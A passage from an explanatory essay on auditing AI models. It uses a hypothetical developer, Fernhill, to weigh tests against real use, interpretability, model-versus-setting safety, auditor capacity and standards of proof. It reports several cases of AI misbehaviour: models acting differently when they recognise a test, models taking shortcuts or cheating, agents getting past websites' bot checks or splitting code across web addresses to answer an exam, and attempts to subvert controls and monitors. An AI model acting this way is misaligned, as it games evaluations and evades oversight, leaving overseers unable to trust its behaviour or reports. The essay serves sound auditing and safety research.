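Public bodies can miss things for other reasons too. Raji, Xu and colleagues point out in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that the US standards agency tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups, and began to do so only after an outside group exposed the problem. Some of the software turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues therefore want the law to allow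 for audits by academics, journalists and campaigners, who choose their own questions and don't need an invitation.

Under a division of this kind, the regulator might send an accounting firm from its list to check whether Fernhill follows the rule about copying weights. Government scientists would test whether Fernhill 3 helps novices with biological weapons, and the law would protect outside researchers who test the public product. Fernhill would help pay for the first two through a levy, but would not choose any of the three groups.

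## Why do auditors disagree about what is technically possible?

Even auditors with no financial tie to Fernhill could disagree about which of its eight claims anyone can check. Sometimes they disagree because nobody has the evidence yet. They may also mean different things by "safe" or "audit", or one may be willing to sign with more doubt than another. Writing out both arguments and looking for the premise that only one side accepts helps show which kind of disagreement it is.

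### Test environments or real use

Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone". The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
2. Test environments contain clues that give them away.
3. In ordinary use, a model has less reason to think that an auditor is watching.
4. So auditors need to sample ordinary use.

Jacob Steinhardt's objection starts from what an audit is for:

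1. An audit should warn people about a problem before it happens.
2. Ordinary use contains only situations that have already come up.
3. So a random sample of ordinary use is not enough.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a new trick for getting improper refunds. An auditor who reads 3,000 random conversations has about a 3% chance of seeing it, and no chance of seeing a trick that customers will invent next month. To anticipate that trick, the auditor has to build a test of a situation that hasn't happened yet. The two therefore disagree about whether a model's behaviour in a well-built test carries over to real use, which Steinhardt's approach assumes and Chiodo doubts.

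The best direct evidence comes from an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), of agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' success rates in safety tests with those in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what people usually fear.

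Hsu and Arnesen think the models may have misjudged what the tests were for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about a test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions.

For example, during a test, Fernhill's agent might see a notice that refunds above $200 need a manager's approval. If it guesses that the test measures persistence, it may look for a way around the notice, though in a real shop it would ask the manager. The auditor would then report a fault that customers never see.

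Another experiment found the more familiar problem of a model behaving better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

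The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's line told the model both that it was being tested and what the test measured. Together they suggest that a test can make a model look either better or worse than it is, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction. But a developer can measure the gap for a particular model, and OpenAI has started to track it. An auditor could ask for those figures, or replay real conversations from Fernhill's logs with one detail changed, such as the refund limit.

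Steinhardt's own lab, Transluce, also looks at what AI agents do outside tests, and publishes investigations of their activity on the public internet. In one case, agents working on public benchmarks tried to get past websites' checks for bots. In another, an agent answered an exam question using code split across 42 web addresses. A benchmark score would not have revealed either behavior. But Transluce could not identify the model or its operator in the exam case, so nobody could have used that finding in an audit of a particular company.

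### Looking inside the model

Interpretability may offer a way around this problem. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of the organisation's plans, accepts that behavioural tests can't guarantee safety. It says that explanations of a model's internal mechanism should give better guarantees, including about untested situations.

Supporters and sceptics of examining a model's internals in audits agree that tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, and that the model's internal structure determines what it does with the rest. Supporters think researchers can read this structure accurately enough for an auditor to sign a finding about untested situations. Sceptics think the tools for reading it still miss too much and produce too many false positives, so auditors can use them only to decide where to look.

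The disagreement is therefore about error rates, and an example shows why they matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and a tool flags 80% of those models but also 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Hidden aim | No hidden aim | Share with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the model | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Tool finds nothing | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |

A flag raises the chance of a hidden aim from 5% to 30%, which is enough to justify investigating Fernhill but not accusing it of anything. A clean result lowers the chance to 1.2%, but it would lower it only to 3.4% if the tool caught just 40% of hidden aims.

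Researchers can measure these rates on models in which they have planted a behaviour, as in the blind auditing experiments. Nobody knows the rates for aims that arise in ordinary training, because nobody has a collection of models known to have such aims. Until someone does, an auditor can't turn a clean result into a reliable figure.

Anthropic's recent work shows how much audit tools have improved. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator used interpretability tools to review each test conversation, and a judge model scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus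 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, as cheema points out. It could have made the model more careful, less careful or just more talkative. An auditor could report the 43% as the result of a stated procedure, but could not use it to say how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

Researchers could get some of the missing evidence by weakening a model's internal signal associated with being tested, rerunning the same conversations and seeing what changes. But changing a model's internal activity can have other effects. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make models more honest this way, the models confessed to faults they didn't have.

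How much accuracy a user needs also depends on the job. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will use interpretability at OpenAI mainly to monitor training runs, find faults in them and improve alignment. An engineer doing this work benefits even if only three of ten leads turn out to be real faults, but an auditor who published ten accusations and got seven wrong would do serious harm.

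Apollo's own project at OpenAI doesn't rely on one kind of evidence either. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by models to undermine the controls on them:

- Training did not reward it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it when used inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim could fail without the others failing, so an auditor can learn more from them together than from a single search for bad intentions. For now, interpretability can support a finding that a particular fault exists if the auditor confirms it another way, such as by tracing it to training data. It can't yet support a finding that a model has no such faults.

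### Does safety belong to the model or the setting?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the question people often ask, whether a model is safe, has no answer until somebody specifies the setting in which it is used. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Whether the email does harm depends on who sends it, who receives it and what protections exist, and the model has little of this information.

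People who want certificates for models can accept the point about emails and still object. Some abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a nerve agent, would be dangerous in any setting that a malicious person controlled. Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights controls the setting. The public therefore needs to know something about the model itself.

The two sides disagree about whether any important facts about a model hold across settings. What a model can do seems to vary less between settings than what it tends to do. In peralice's experiment, one added line cut a model's cheating by about four-fifths, so "this model cheats 34% of the time" was true only for a particular prompt. Fernhill's biology result concerns an ability, so it would still hold if the agent's instructions were rewritten, though new tools might change it.

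If Fernhill never releases a model, the model's setting is Fernhill's own offices and servers. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation.

An auditor of Fernhill 3 should therefore issue two narrower statements instead of a single safety certificate, one about the model's abilities and one about how a product behaves in a named setting. A travel company that built a booking agent on Fernhill 3 could rely on the statement about abilities, as long as it added no new tools, but would need its own evidence of how the agent behaves.

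If 5,000 businesses use the model, nobody can audit each one. An auditor could instead certify a range of settings, such as shops with refund limits up to $500 and no tools beyond a stated list. Similarly, the manufacturer of an extension lead prints a maximum current on it but doesn't promise that every house with one is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument matters little for what CDT calls simple systems in well-defined uses, because the auditor already checks the setting along with the system. It matters much more for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't list all the settings in which people will use it.

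### Can the number of auditors keep up?

Chiodo claims that an audit team must include a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would make audits scarce. Those who want many more audits hope they can be done with fewer experts.

| | Chiodo | Supporters of rapid growth |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Auditors can judge only work that they understand | Much audit work repeats the same checks |
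| Premise | Each role on a development team needs different knowledge | Experts can write those checks down, or build tools that carry them out |
| Conclusion | Every role needs a matching expert on the audit team | A few experts can support many audits |

Some of this disagreement disappears if several organisations share an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one firm lacks the expertise. An accounting firm, a security company and a group of machine-learning researchers could cover all the roles between them. Apollo Research also wanted auditors to specialise, but thought several should do the same task at once so that one could catch what another missed.

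Auditors still disagree about how much of an expert's judgement can go into a checklist or a tool. At Fernhill, anyone with a checklist could confirm that two people approved a change to the model's training, but only someone who had trained models would be likely to notice that the change also rewarded the model for hiding its shortcuts.

METR's work offers evidence for both views. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. An AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning also caught the model cheating many times. But Anthropic's mistaken answer to a similar checklist was discovered only because someone at METR recognised that it needed more detail.

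AI tools could help the few available experts do more, and Transluce is training specialised models to test other models and answer questions about them. So far, such tools seem better at running tests than designing them. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An auditor needs both skills to decide what to test and whether a company's reasoning is sound.

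Testing is also becoming harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate models' "time horizons" for METR. A time horizon of one hour means a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

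At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If an evaluator then had five people attempt each of 20 tasks of that length, to find out how long they take, the attempts would add up to about 15 years of work for one person. The evaluator could hire more people or estimate the times instead, but estimates would make the results less certain.

Measured time horizons are already fairly uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon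 anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. A safety framework with a threshold of 40 hours would therefore be as hard to audit as one based on the speed of a company's research.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale can also represent unequal progress. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

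Legislators may soon ask for more audits. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Apollo's project at OpenAI, with six people studying one kind of risk, gives a rough idea of the staff this might take. Doing the same continuously at six companies would take 36 people, or 144 if each company had a team of six for each of the four risk categories that Brundage and colleagues list.

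That number is small for the accounting profession but large for this field. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuing audits "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until there are enough independent auditors.

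Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, and a body to oversee the auditors. These could encourage people to become auditors, but they wouldn't quickly produce auditors who have trained a frontier model, since only a few companies do that work. Chiodo is therefore probably right about the hardest parts of an audit, while supporters of rapid growth are right about the records and controls, where most of the checking is routine.

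### How sure does an auditor have to be?

Accountants, security assessors and machine-learning evaluators can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they are used to answering different questions. They might disagree, for example, about Fernhill's claim that its agent turned down 291 of 300 improper refund requests.

| | Usual question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Did Fernhill report the score correctly under its written protocol? | Yes, and the accountant can sign |
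| Security assessor | Can an attacker get an improper refund? | Yes, nine requests worked, so Fernhill has something to fix |
| Machine-learning evaluator | How often does the agent fail on requests like these? | Probably between 1.6% and 5.6% of the time |

All three answers are correct. These are only habits, and many firms employ people from more than one of these professions. Desai argues that AI assurance needs both technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, and assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence. Neither background automatically qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

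Auditors disagree more seriously about a claim like "the risk of catastrophe is very low". An accountant might reason that readers rely on a signature without seeing the evidence, so nobody should sign without a clear criterion and a small chance of being wrong. The accountant would conclude that this claim can't be audited because it meets neither condition. An evaluator might reason that Fernhill will release its model whether or not anyone signs, and that somebody should provide an honest estimate that states its uncertainty, because experts can produce one and it would help people decide what to do.

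METR chose to give such an estimate in its November review of Anthropic's research, though many accountants would have refused to give an opinion on the same evidence. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

The accountant and the evaluator need not disagree about the evidence at all. They split on whether a doubtful conclusion is better for readers than none, and a little algebra shows what that depends on. Let p be the chance that a favourable conclusion is wrong. Let F be the harm from publishing it if it is wrong, and S the harm from staying silent if it is right. Publishing does less expected harm than silence when

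p × F < (1 − p) × S

which is the same as

p < S ÷ (F + S)

If false assurance is 19 times as harmful as needless silence, the auditor should publish only when the chance of being wrong is below 5%. If the two are equally harmful, the auditor should publish whenever the conclusion is more likely right than wrong. Two auditors who both put the chance of error at 20% could therefore make opposite decisions because they weigh these harms differently, without either being mistaken about AI.

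F depends partly on how readers treat the report. If they read "low risk, with serious doubts" as "safe", publishing it does more harm. Researchers could test this by showing such a report to buyers and officials and asking what they would do next. The choice is also less stark when an audit looks for faults. Apollo Research argues that an audit can be worthwhile without being completely successful, because finding some flaws already reduces the risk. Apollo also lists false confidence, the accountant's main worry, among the dangers of auditing.

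### Facts, words and acceptable risk

One way to sort the five disputes is by what would settle them. A dispute is about facts if both sides would agree once they had every measurement they wanted. It is about words if they would still disagree but could end the argument by choosing clearer terms. If neither would help, they probably disagree about how much risk to accept.

| Dispute | Mainly about | What could settle it |
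|---|---|---|
| Test environments or real use | Facts | Comparing the same decisions in tests and in real use, model by model |
| Looking inside the model | Facts | Measuring how often the tools miss real faults or report false ones |
| Model or setting | Words | Saying "can't do this" or "behaves well here" instead of "safe" |
| Pace and skill | Facts | Giving mixed teams and expert teams the same company to audit, with known faults |
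| Standard of proof | Acceptable risk | A decision by someone with the authority to make it |

These disputes partly overlap. Even if auditors knew exactly how often interpretability tools miss faults, somebody would have to decide how many missed faults are too many. The dispute about models and settings includes a factual question about which abilities a model keeps when its tools change.

The word "audit" causes confusion in all five. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, describes an AI audit as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as requiring deep access to non-public information. Metaxa could therefore say that an outsider can audit Fernhill 3 without Fernhill's permission, and Brundage could disagree, even if they agreed about everything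 such an outsider could learn.

Vague terms can also affect policy. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen of CDT describes a "terminological slipperiness" and worries that people will assume some assessments are superior just because they are technical or independent. For example, a legislature that required "red-teaming" without stating its purpose might get a broad search for faults when it wanted a thorough test for one specific fault.

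Better definitions would resolve some of these disagreements fairly easily, and experiments could narrow the factual ones. Neither would settle how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can tell the public how likely a conclusion is to be wrong, but has no special authority to decide for the public that a 5% chance is low enough.
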